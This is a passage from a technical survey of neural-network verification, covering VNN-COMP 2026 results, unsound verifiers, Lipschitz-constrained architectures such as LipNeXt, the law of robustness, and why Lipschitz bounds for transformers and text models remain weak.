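Some of the questions are close to what Ammann hopes to do with certificate functions. One set is about whether a safety certificate holds at every state in a bounded space, for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, and half of the certificates were false. Another set is about a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions, and a Lyapunov function meant to show that the controller is stable. The tool settled all 80 questions and produced 68 proofs. But the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs hold for that network, and somebody would still have to bound the difference between it and a real drone.

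The power-flow questions look like a step towards the electricity grid, another application that Ammann has in mind. The networks predict how much each generator should produce, and the specification is that the prediction never violates the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance when demand varies a little. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions. This is a useful check on the predictor, but it covers only one set of demands around one known solution, and doesn't cover how the grid behaves over the following hour.

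The competition also included 100 networks that encode random examples of the NP-complete logic puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. There are about 10^30 ways to assign yes or no to 100 variables, but four tools settled all 100 puzzles, with less than two minutes for each. So the tools can solve particular puzzles of this size despite the exponential worst case, but they couldn't solve much larger ones.

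Branch and bound seems to account for much of this success. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting doesn't explain the whole gap in proofs.

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write most of a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. It came second, settling 3,108 questions. This result is evidence that AI can build verifiers quickly, but it doesn't show that AI can find much better ways to verify, because most of the techniques Vibecheck combines were already known.

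The main track had 16 sets of questions in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026, so the overall shares aren't comparable and it is hard to say how much the field has improved in a year.

### When verifiers disagree

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. Agate, an unfinished entry, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals don't separate faulty counterexamples, which waste people's time, from false proofs, which could get a dangerous system approved.

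If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the specification, the proof was false. Borderline cases need special rules because of rounding errors. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes undetected and still earns points.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which their attack succeeded, so it contains few known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT settled only 49 of 200 questions on the CIFAR-100 networks and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but they need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

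α,β-CROWN's developers contributed SoundnessBench to catch false proofs. It is a set of 60 questions in which some counterexamples are hidden from the usual search methods. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, and α,β-CROWN made its only mistake there.

The scoring tolerates more errors than a gatekeeper could. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a team gains on average by answering whenever its tool is more than about 94 per cent likely to be right. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every claimed proof in a form that another program can check. The correctness of a result would then no longer depend on thousands of lines of fast GPU code, an advantage that Tegmark and Omohundro also see in proof-carrying code.

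### Why parameter count misleads

The largest language models with published sizes have more than a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16. That ratio doesn't measure how much verifiers must improve, because the table shows that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Five tools settled every question about the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters, while α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions unresolved for the vision transformers, which have about 70,000.

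Memory is the one requirement that clearly grows with the network. Standard tools need the weights and the linear bounds to fit on one GPU. For a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 gigabytes to bound the output around 2,048 inputs at once. Splitting the work between two GPUs cut this to 13.5 gigabytes on each. Another scheme, which splits only the stored weights, saved about a third of the memory on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for each neuron took more memory than the weights. More hardware can solve the memory problem, but it can't offset the doubling in the number of cases with each undecided neuron.

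The number of undecided neurons depends heavily on the size of the region. A network might have 10,000 neurons whose inputs, at the centre of the region, are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the region is so small that no neuron's input can move by more than 0.001, about 10 neurons are undecided, which gives 1,024 cases. With the same parameters and a region ten times as wide, about 100 neurons are undecided, which gives about 10^30 cases.

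Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a neuron's value z is always between 1 and 3, so that the neuron is always on. We can replace it by

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which always equals z but contains two undecided neurons. A set of questions called Relusplitter makes existing networks harder in this way, by turning decided neurons into undecided ones without changing the output. SuperSimple settled only 52 of its 120 questions, though α,β-CROWN still settled them all.

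The number of inputs determines whether a verifier can split the input region. Cutting each of ACAS Xu's five input ranges in half gives 32 smaller boxes, and a computer can repeat this several times. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cover their whole square domain. With 3,072 inputs, one round of halving would give more than 10^900 boxes, so verifiers have to split neurons instead.

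A specification is much easier to prove when the network satisfies it by a wide margin. If a score never exceeds 5.0 in some region and the first bound shows that it stays below 5.8, that bound proves a limit of 6 without any splitting. Proving a limit of 5.1 on the same network and region might take millions of branches.

For a language model, it isn't clear what region to verify. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness step gives a box of possible images, but sentences with the same meaning don't form a box. One alternative is to verify every text up to a certain length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 texts of just ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try them all in the worst case, and concludes that verification is infeasible unless the set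 of texts has a structure the verifier can exploit. The argument is right for black boxes, but it doesn't rule out verifiers that read the weights, as all the methods in this section do. Bound propagation, for example, covers infinitely many images without trying each one.

One way around the problem is to verify only a small network that works on a larger one's output, as with the competition's sentence classifiers. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters uses 30 numbers per sentence to classify it, for instance by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers generated many rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 662 of 1,080 cases it found a point where the answer was wrong,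 although that point may not correspond to any actual sentence. Where it did find a proof, the proof covers only rewordings that land inside the box, and it doesn't cover the language model, which is far larger than the classifier.

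## Can a network be trained so that its bound is small, and what does that cost?

So far, people have trained a network first and looked for a bound afterwards, but they can also choose a design whose bound stays small whatever training does to the weights. Knowing L exactly doesn't help much if the boundaries between classes run close to the images, and ordinary training does nothing to push them away. Brau and colleagues conclude that a useful certificate requires both a network with a known L and a training method that produces large margins.

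### Layers that never stretch

The usual design gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product bound is also at most 1, however many layers the network has.

The simplest way to keep the bound small is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its norm. But the product bound can still be loose. In the earlier example, one matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the other does the reverse. After normalisation, the first matrix multiplies the coordinates by 1 and 0.01, and the second by 0.01 and 1. The bound is 1, but together the two layers shrink every vector by a factor of 100. The network is very stable, but its scores barely differ, so its margins are tiny.

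Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does. For a chain of such layers the product bound is exact, at least until we add activation functions. The difficulty is that an ordinary training step changes each weight separately and so destroys the orthogonality. One solution is the Cayley transform,

W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A),

which gives an orthogonal matrix for any A whose transpose is −A. If A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. Training can replace the 0.5 by any other number and the result is still a rotation.

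ReLU works poorly in such a network because it turns all negative numbers into 0, which discards differences between inputs. Even |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a product bound of √2 · √2 = 2 when written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Designers therefore prefer activations that preserve more of these differences, such as the absolute value itself or a function that sorts pairs of numbers.

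Semidefinite parameterisations keep ReLU and use the fact that its slope lies between 0 and 1. Consider a layer that computes x − 2 · ReLU(x). If we bound the two terms separately, the constant could be as large as 1 + 2 = 3. But the slope of the whole expression is 1 minus twice the slope of ReLU, so it lies between −1 and 1. The same argument works for

x − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

with any matrix W. A family of designs called Sandwich goes further and builds the conditions of LipSDP into the layers. Every setting of the trainable numbers then satisfies them, and nobody has to solve a semidefinite program to check the finished network.

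### Why the margin becomes scarce

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still draw complex boundaries between classes, because a label depends only on which score is highest. If a network g has constant L, then g/L has a constant of 1 and gives every input the same label as g does. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues make this argument in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021). To support it, they assigned random labels to the photographs of CIFAR-100 and trained a network with a constant of 1 until it reproduced 99.96 per cent of those labels.

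Dividing by L doesn't improve any certificate, though, because the margin shrinks by the same factor.

The limit restricts what a network can do when the size of its output matters. If a controller has to open a valve by five units when a sensor reading rises by one, its Lipschitz constant can't be 1 in those units.

Once L is fixed, training can no longer raise the margins by scaling up the scores, so it has to move the boundary away from the images. The distance between images of different classes limits how far the boundary can be from both. Suppose a network with L = 1 has a single score f, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and that a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 0.5 apart. The score can differ by at most 0.5 between the two pictures, so their certified radii, which equal |f|, add up to at most 0.5. Moving the boundary towards the dog enlarges the cat's radius and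 shrinks the dog's.

The loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises, determines how training uses this room. For an image with score f on the correct side, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + e^(−τf)),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 1, an image with f = 0.2 has a loss of 0.60, not much below the 0.69 of an image on the boundary. Training can then lower the average loss by giving up on a few difficult images to increase the margins of many easy ones. With τ = 100, the loss of the same image is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so almost all the remaining loss comes from images that are misclassified or very close to the boundary.

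Most software uses τ = 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues partly blame this for the poor accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks. With a better setting, a small network with a constant of 1 reached 88.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also prove that at the other extreme, as τ approaches 0, training maximises the average certified radius (counting misclassified images as negative), and that for some data the resulting network is barely better than guessing. They claim that these networks are as accurate as ordinary ones. This is true in the sense that they can represent the same boundaries, but the certified radius at that accuracy may be too small to be useful.

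### The best certified accuracy so far

Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, a method with probabilistic guarantees, currently perform best against changes measured in the Euclidean norm, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The largest Lipschitz networks with published certificates seem to be those in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which have up to 2 billion parameters.

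LipNeXt consists mainly of orthogonal matrices. Each training step multiplies each matrix by an approximately computed small rotation. After every pass through the data, the software replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network moves some of its features one position sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that among the simplest filters, which treat each feature separately, only such shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve the length of every input. They avoid attention, the mechanism behind transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

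The table compares LipNeXt with earlier designs, using the figures in their paper. All radii are in the Euclidean norm.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025), with synthetic training images | 68 million | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
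| CIFAR-10 | the same LipNeXt | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025), with synthetic training images | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for the larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss of ordinary accuracy is now small, since a typical unconstrained network reaches about 95 per cent. The loss is still large on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, an unconstrained network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, gets about 76 per cent right. The best unconstrained networks have exceeded 88 per cent since 2020, using much more training data. LipNeXt gets 57 per cent with about 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Increasing the required radius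 from 0.14 to 1 reduces accuracy by another 16 percentage points.

A radius of 0.14 covers a change of one brightness step in each of 1,296 inputs, and a radius of 1 covers one step in each of 65,025. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 inputs, and the photographs for VGG16 had 150,528. People can't see changes this small, so the certificates establish much less stability than we expect from human vision. Moving a photograph one pixel to the side typically changes it by much more than 1 in the Euclidean norm, so even the certificates for the larger radius don't cover that shift.

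Computing the certificates takes very little work, however. LipNeXt has about 14 times as many parameters as VGG16, the largest network in the verification competition, but certifying an image takes only one run of the network. Training is not especially slow either. On eight GPUs, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the version with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. So a suitable design removes most of the computation needed for verification, but it makes the network less accurate.

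Hu and colleagues emphasise that their results keep improving with network size, but the improvement is slow. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, doubling the width of the network, which roughly quadruples the parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 3 to 4 points. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers didn't raise it. On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 0.14 and 1.3 at radius 1. At one point per doubling, another 20 points would take about a million times as many parameters.

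On CIFAR-10, extra capacity mostly improved ordinary accuracy. Without synthetic images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. AOL, a design from 2022, certified 49.0 per cent at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6 per cent. A bigger network doesn't remove this trade-off, which Béthune and colleagues describe.

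### Making the product bound part of the loss

Orthogonal layers fix the bound in advance. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, instead leave the weights unconstrained and add the product bound K to the loss, multiplied by a penalty factor μ. From time to time they multiply μ by K/L*, where L* is the target bound, which raises the penalty when K is above the target and lowers it when K is below.

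This can work because many sets of weights compute the same function but have different product bounds, as with rescaled neurons. For the two matrices that undo each other, a penalty moves training towards two identity matrices, which compute the same function but lower the bound from 100 to 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that for a purely linear network that has to leave every vector unchanged, the bound is smallest, and exact, when each matrix stretches all directions equally.

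They also replace ReLU. Each neuron with input u passes on two numbers, cos u and sin u. The slopes are −sin u and cos u, whose squares always add up to 1, so a small change keeps its length and no neuron can be dead. Biases also become visible to the bound, because

sin(u + b) = sin b · cos u + cos b · sin u,

which turns the bias b into two ordinary weights. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always 0. With biases, its product bound is 2. In the new form the weights cancel, and the bound is 0 as well.

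Kuang and colleagues trained classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST for ten target values of L from 10 to 100. Their method had the lowest training loss for the seven largest targets, and an older design with semidefinite layers did better for the three smallest. At a target of 100, their method's loss was 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Sandwich. An ordinary ReLU network trained with the penalty also had a lower loss than Sandwich at the three largest targets, so part of the gain comes from the penalty and not from the cosines and sines.

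The paper reports no certified accuracy, but we can estimate the effect of the losses on the radius. An image with a small cross-entropy loss ℓ has a margin of at least about −ln ℓ. At L* = 100 this gives 18.6 for the new method and 17.7 for Sandwich, so a loss 2.5 times lower enlarges the radius by only about 5 per cent. Changing the target has a much larger effect. Going from L* = 100 to L* = 10 reduces the new method's margin from 18.6 to 7.5, but L is ten times smaller, so the radius is four times larger. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method and target, so tightening the bound barely affects accuracy on such an easy task.

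In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They required a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, in a norm that each network could learn separately. Their networks reconstructed images of digits with 12 to 24 per cent less error than the best linear method, while the other constrained networks were about as good as the linear method or worse. This is good evidence that their design can represent more under the same limit. Because each network has its own norm, the result doesn't show that the networks are equally stable in the Euclidean norm.

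### Training towards a proof about a whole region

All the certificates above cover small neighbourhoods of particular images. A safety specification for a controller usually has to hold in a much larger region, such as every state from which the system might start. In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) studied this problem on an artificial task called Adversarial Spheres. Each input is a point in d dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to give a negative output for points on the inner sphere and a positive output for points on the outer one.

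The specification was that the output never exceeds 0 for any input of Euclidean length at most 1. A network that satisfies it never mistakes an inner point for an outer one, so it has perfect recall for the inner class. If the inner points were dangerous states, the network would never miss one. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this reliably, and an attack can still find counterexamples for very accurate networks. When a trained network did satisfy the specification, its weights were so large that fast verifiers couldn't prove it.

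Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore trained the network and the proof together. They describe each neuron z = ReLU(u) by the conditions

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z(z − u) = 0,

and relax these into a semidefinite program. As with LipSDP, any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound on the output. Training adjusts the multipliers to tighten the bound and the weights to improve the classification, while pushing the bound below 0. A standard solver then checks the finished network. The table shows some of the results, with verification times on a laptop processor.

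| Input dimensions | Recall for the inner class | Accuracy | Semidefinite verification | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100%, proved | 91.8% | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 8 | 100%, proved | 93.4% | 3 s | 106 s |
| 10 | 100%, proved | 96.9% | 2.4 s | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 20 | 100%, proved | 93.0% | 10 s | timed out |
| 40 | 100%, proved | 91.8% | 163 s | timed out |

Perfect recall would be worthless by itself, since a network that always answers "inner" has it too. With equal numbers of inner and outer points, such a network is right half of the time, so accuracy shows how many false alarms come with the guarantee. The largest network is 91.8 per cent accurate, so it gets about 84 per cent of the outer points right and raises a false alarm for the other 16 per cent.

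The tool that won the verification competition does so badly here because the region is large. Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove that, for random networks with one hidden layer, the tool's linear bounds get looser in proportion to d. It therefore has to split the region, and the number of pieces grows exponentially. The semidefinite bound over a Euclidean ball stays roughly constant as d grows.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the outer class. The semidefinite program can't separate a sphere from the ball inside it, so a proof that the output is positive on the outer sphere would also apply to the inner one. The choice of norm matters even more. When the spheres were replaced by the surfaces of boxes (spheres in the maximum norm), accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent in two dimensions to 61.7 per cent in five.

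The network with 40 inputs has about 20,000 parameters, and its task could be solved by the formula for the length of a vector. Still, 40 dimensions is a lot for a proof about a whole region. The largest system in a comparable control study that the paper cites, a model of a quadrotor drone, has six. Between 10 and 40 dimensions, verification time grew roughly as the cube of the dimension. If that continued, a network with the 784 inputs of a handwritten digit would take about two weeks to verify. Dalrymple's open agency architecture needs a proof of this kind for a policy that acts over time, which the paper leaves to future work.

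### The law of robustness

There may be a more basic reason why smooth networks have to be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each. They prove that its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the noise. To reach a constant of about 1, a network needs around nd parameters, which is d times as many as it needs just to fit the data. The theorem has three assumptions:

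- The network's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow. It has therefore memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. For any function f with constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is then at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a fixed number.

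Isoperimetry holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function of many variables is almost constant on typical inputs. With d = 784 and c = L = 1, the chance that f(x) differs from its average by 0.2 or more is less than one in three million.

The proof applies this to labels that are coin flips, +1 or −1. A function chosen before seeing the labels is almost constant, so it is very unlikely to be near +1 on one half of the inputs and near −1 on the other. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, again leaving out a logarithm. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to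 inputs that need not satisfy the isoperimetry assumption.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each. For a network with a million parameters,

√(60,000 · 784 / 1,000,000) ≈ 6.9,

and a constant of 1 would take about 47 million parameters. But this is an order of magnitude, and the proved bound is far weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the explicit constants, which include a factor of 1/512. With c = 1, this reduces the 6.9 to at most 0.013, even before the logarithm reduces it further. The explicit version also requires a minimum amount of data. With 60,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, it applies only if the noise accounts for a variance of at least 0.74, when the most that labels between −1 and 1 can have is 1. Bubeck and Sellke suggest thinking of the noise in MNIST as a couple of per cent. Taken literally, then, the theorem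 implies nothing about MNIST.

Even as a rule of thumb, the law is only a lower limit on L. It allows a network with 47 million parameters to be smooth but doesn't guarantee that it will be. The law doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. It also applies to outputs that come close to the value of each label, whereas a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. That is why Béthune and colleagues could fit random labels with a constant of 1, presumably with very small margins. Training a large network and then copying its behaviour into a small one doesn't get around the law, because the small network faces nearly the same limit.

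The right value of d is also uncertain. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150 for MNIST. With 15, the estimate for a million parameters falls from 6.9 to 0.95. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, in a discussion they call "highly speculative", and suggest that good robust networks might not exist yet because nobody has trained one that large. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which with their figure of 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters. The usual benchmark has about 1.3 million training images, which lowers the result to about 50 million. LipNeXt's 2 billion parameters are 40 times the lowest of these estimates and a fiftieth of the highest, so we can't tell from the law whether its 41 per cent certified accuracy is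 due to its size.

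## Do useful bounds exist for transformers and language models?

A standard transformer may have no finite Lipschitz constant because of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a text. Every ReLU network has a finite constant, even if the best known bound on it is enormous. Researchers can ensure that a transformer has one by changing the network or limiting its inputs, but the resulting bound may still be too large to use. Even a small bound would guarantee less about a language model than about an image classifier.

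### Attention multiplies the input by itself

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. For each position i, attention computes a weighted average over all positions,

yᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and V is a learned matrix. The weight Pᵢⱼ is proportional to

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

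where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors with d entries, which the network gets by multiplying xᵢ and xⱼ by two other learned matrices. The weights for each position add up to 1, and the tokens with the largest dot products get most of the weight.

The weights in this average depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer's weights are fixed after training. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention therefore has no finite global Lipschitz constant in any of the common norms.

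Their proof considers a position whose vector is 0. Its dot products with all the vectors are then 0, so every token gets the same weight. If the other vectors are long, a tiny change to this vector can shift much of the weight to one of them. Suppose each token is a single number, the weights are proportional to exp(xᵢ · xⱼ), and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The average at the first position is 0. Changing the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises the average to 5.8. If the tokens are 0, 1,000 and −1,000, changing the first token by 0.001 raises the average to 575. With N tokens, the average at this position initially changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus 1/N, and the variance has no upper limit.

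Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement in which the weight depends on the distance between two tokens, roughly exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²). In the last example, the first token would then give almost all the weight to itself, and a small change would have little effect. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant, but their bound on it grows with the length of the text. The bound rises about 60-fold in the Euclidean norm and about twofold in the maximum norm when the text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million.

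### Bounded inputs help, up to a point

Transformers in use contain normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a roughly fixed length, so attention doesn't receive arbitrarily long vectors. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proved that if no vector is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is at most C · √n for a text of n tokens, where C depends on R and the learned matrices. The paper also measured the local constant on real text in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, where it grew only like the fourth root of n. From 1,000 tokens to a million, √n grows 32-fold and the fourth root 5.6-fold.

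Castin and colleagues constructed input vectors for which the faster growth occurs. But they fed these vectors directly into the attention layer, and it is unclear whether any text would produce them, so the reachability problem arises here too.

For very long texts, another bound doesn't depend on n and grows like R² · exp(CR²). Castin and colleagues prove that it can't be improved much. With C = 1, this expression is 2.7 for R = 1 but 1.8 trillion for R = 5.

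Normalisation divides each vector by its length, which can move short vectors much further apart. Two vectors of length 0.001 that point in opposite directions start 0.002 apart and end up 2 apart, a 1,000-fold increase. This factor grows without limit as the vectors get shorter. Castin and colleagues' bound for vectors of length 1 leaves out this stretching, although they suggest that the bound directly covers normalisation followed by attention. Software usually adds a small number to the length before dividing, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but large.

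Local bounds can be much smaller. The variance in Kim and colleagues' formula depends on how attention distributes weight across the tokens. For two tokens at 10 and −10, the variance is 100 if each gets half the weight, but 0.4 if one gets 99.9 per cent. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses this kind of information to derive a tighter local bound than earlier ones for several vision models. A certificate, however, needs a bound that holds throughout a region, including any points where the weight is more evenly spread.

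### Training a transformer with a limit on L

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a finite bound on L throughout training. They changed the usual design in four ways:

- After each training step, they shrink any weight matrix that stretches vectors by more than a chosen factor, the cap. Their training method, Muon, changes each matrix by an amount of known size, so they can calculate how much shrinking it needs.
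- An ordinary transformer adds the output of each block to its input. Even if the block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 24 such additions can give 2^24, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead take 23/24 of the input and 1/24 of the block's output, which keeps the constant at 1.
- They divide the dot products in attention by d instead of √d, and the result of attention by 3. Attention then has a constant of at most 1 as long as its inputs have length at most 1.
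- They remove the normalisation layers.

Here, the length of a vector means its root mean square (RMS), the square root of its average squared entry, and the length for a whole text is the largest RMS at any position.

This worked well on a small scale. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works with 60 per cent accuracy. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

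They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. For comparison, they rebuilt LipsFormer, an earlier design.

| Model | Cap on each matrix | Bound on L | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
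| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

The model with L = 10 is much worse than the baseline. Its loss of 5.05 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model that matches the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless for certification. With a margin of 2, the certified radius would be at most about 10^−264, far below the smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can hold, which is about 10^−45.

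The figure of 10^264 comes from assuming the worst case at every step. With a cap of 16, a block with two weight matrices can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 227. Mixing the block's output with 23/24 of its input reduces this to about tenfold growth per block, so the bound on vector length reaches 10^10 after ten blocks. The bound for attention contains the product of two such lengths, or 10^20 for a single layer, and the bounds for all the layers are then multiplied together.

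In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation (an entry of a vector inside the network) exceeded 160. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case and that their bound may be loose. They are very likely right, but a sample of activations can't prove it. The largest activation also gives no lower limit on L, because it isn't a slope. These figures are compatible with a true constant of 100 or 10^100. Tighter methods exist for simpler networks, but Newhouse and colleagues leave them to future work.

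The caps did help with training. The capped versions trained stably without the usual normalisation, while the same design without caps failed to train. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no Lipschitz transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the usual design for images. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) is useful background on what functions such transformers can represent, but it doesn't supply a certificate for a trained model.

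### Bounds for parts of a trained model

Another option is to leave the model as it is and bound the blocks separately. *BlockCert* (2025) describes a method that extracts a copy of each block of a trained transformer and bounds the difference between the assembled copy and the original. If block i has a copying error of at most εᵢ and a Lipschitz constant of Lᵢ, then later blocks can magnify the error, and the total is at most

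Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_N.

If each of 20 blocks has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and adds an error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.2. If the constants are 2, the bound rises to about 10,500.

*BlockCert* acknowledges that nobody can currently prove a constant of 1 for all the blocks of a real transformer. It therefore assumes this constant and uses errors measured on sample prompts, so the total isn't a formal guarantee about other prompts. It does certify local constants for some layers without attention in TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters.

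### What would a small bound mean for text?

Suppose that someone trained a good language model with L = 10. The certificate would cover small changes to the embeddings, but users change whole words. The embeddings in Newhouse and colleagues' models have an RMS length of at most 1. Two embeddings of that length at right angles are about 1.4 apart, so swapping them could change each score by up to 14. To guarantee that the most likely next token stays the same, its score would have to be at least 28 above the runner-up's, which makes it more than 10^12 times as probable. Language models rarely favor one token that strongly, and usually shouldn't.

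A smaller distance between embeddings wouldn't guarantee similar meaning either. "Increase" and "reduce" occur in similar sentences, so a model may give them similar embeddings, but swapping one for the other before "the dose" reverses the meaning. Conversely, two sentences can mean the same thing but have different numbers of tokens, and then there is no obvious way to subtract one list of vectors from the other.

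One can instead measure the distance between the texts themselves, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) computed Lipschitz constants with respect to this distance for convolutional text classifiers, and trained classifiers with a constant of 1. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, certified accuracy was 38.8 per cent for one edit and 13.9 per cent for two.

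These figures are low. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always answers "sport" has a certified accuracy of 25 per cent for any number of edits. The method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones, which is a real advance, but exhaustive testing is also feasible for one edit. A text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 30 has about 6,000 neighbours at distance 1, and a computer can run a small classifier on all of them. A certificate starts to save a lot of work at distance 2, where there are around 18 million neighbours.

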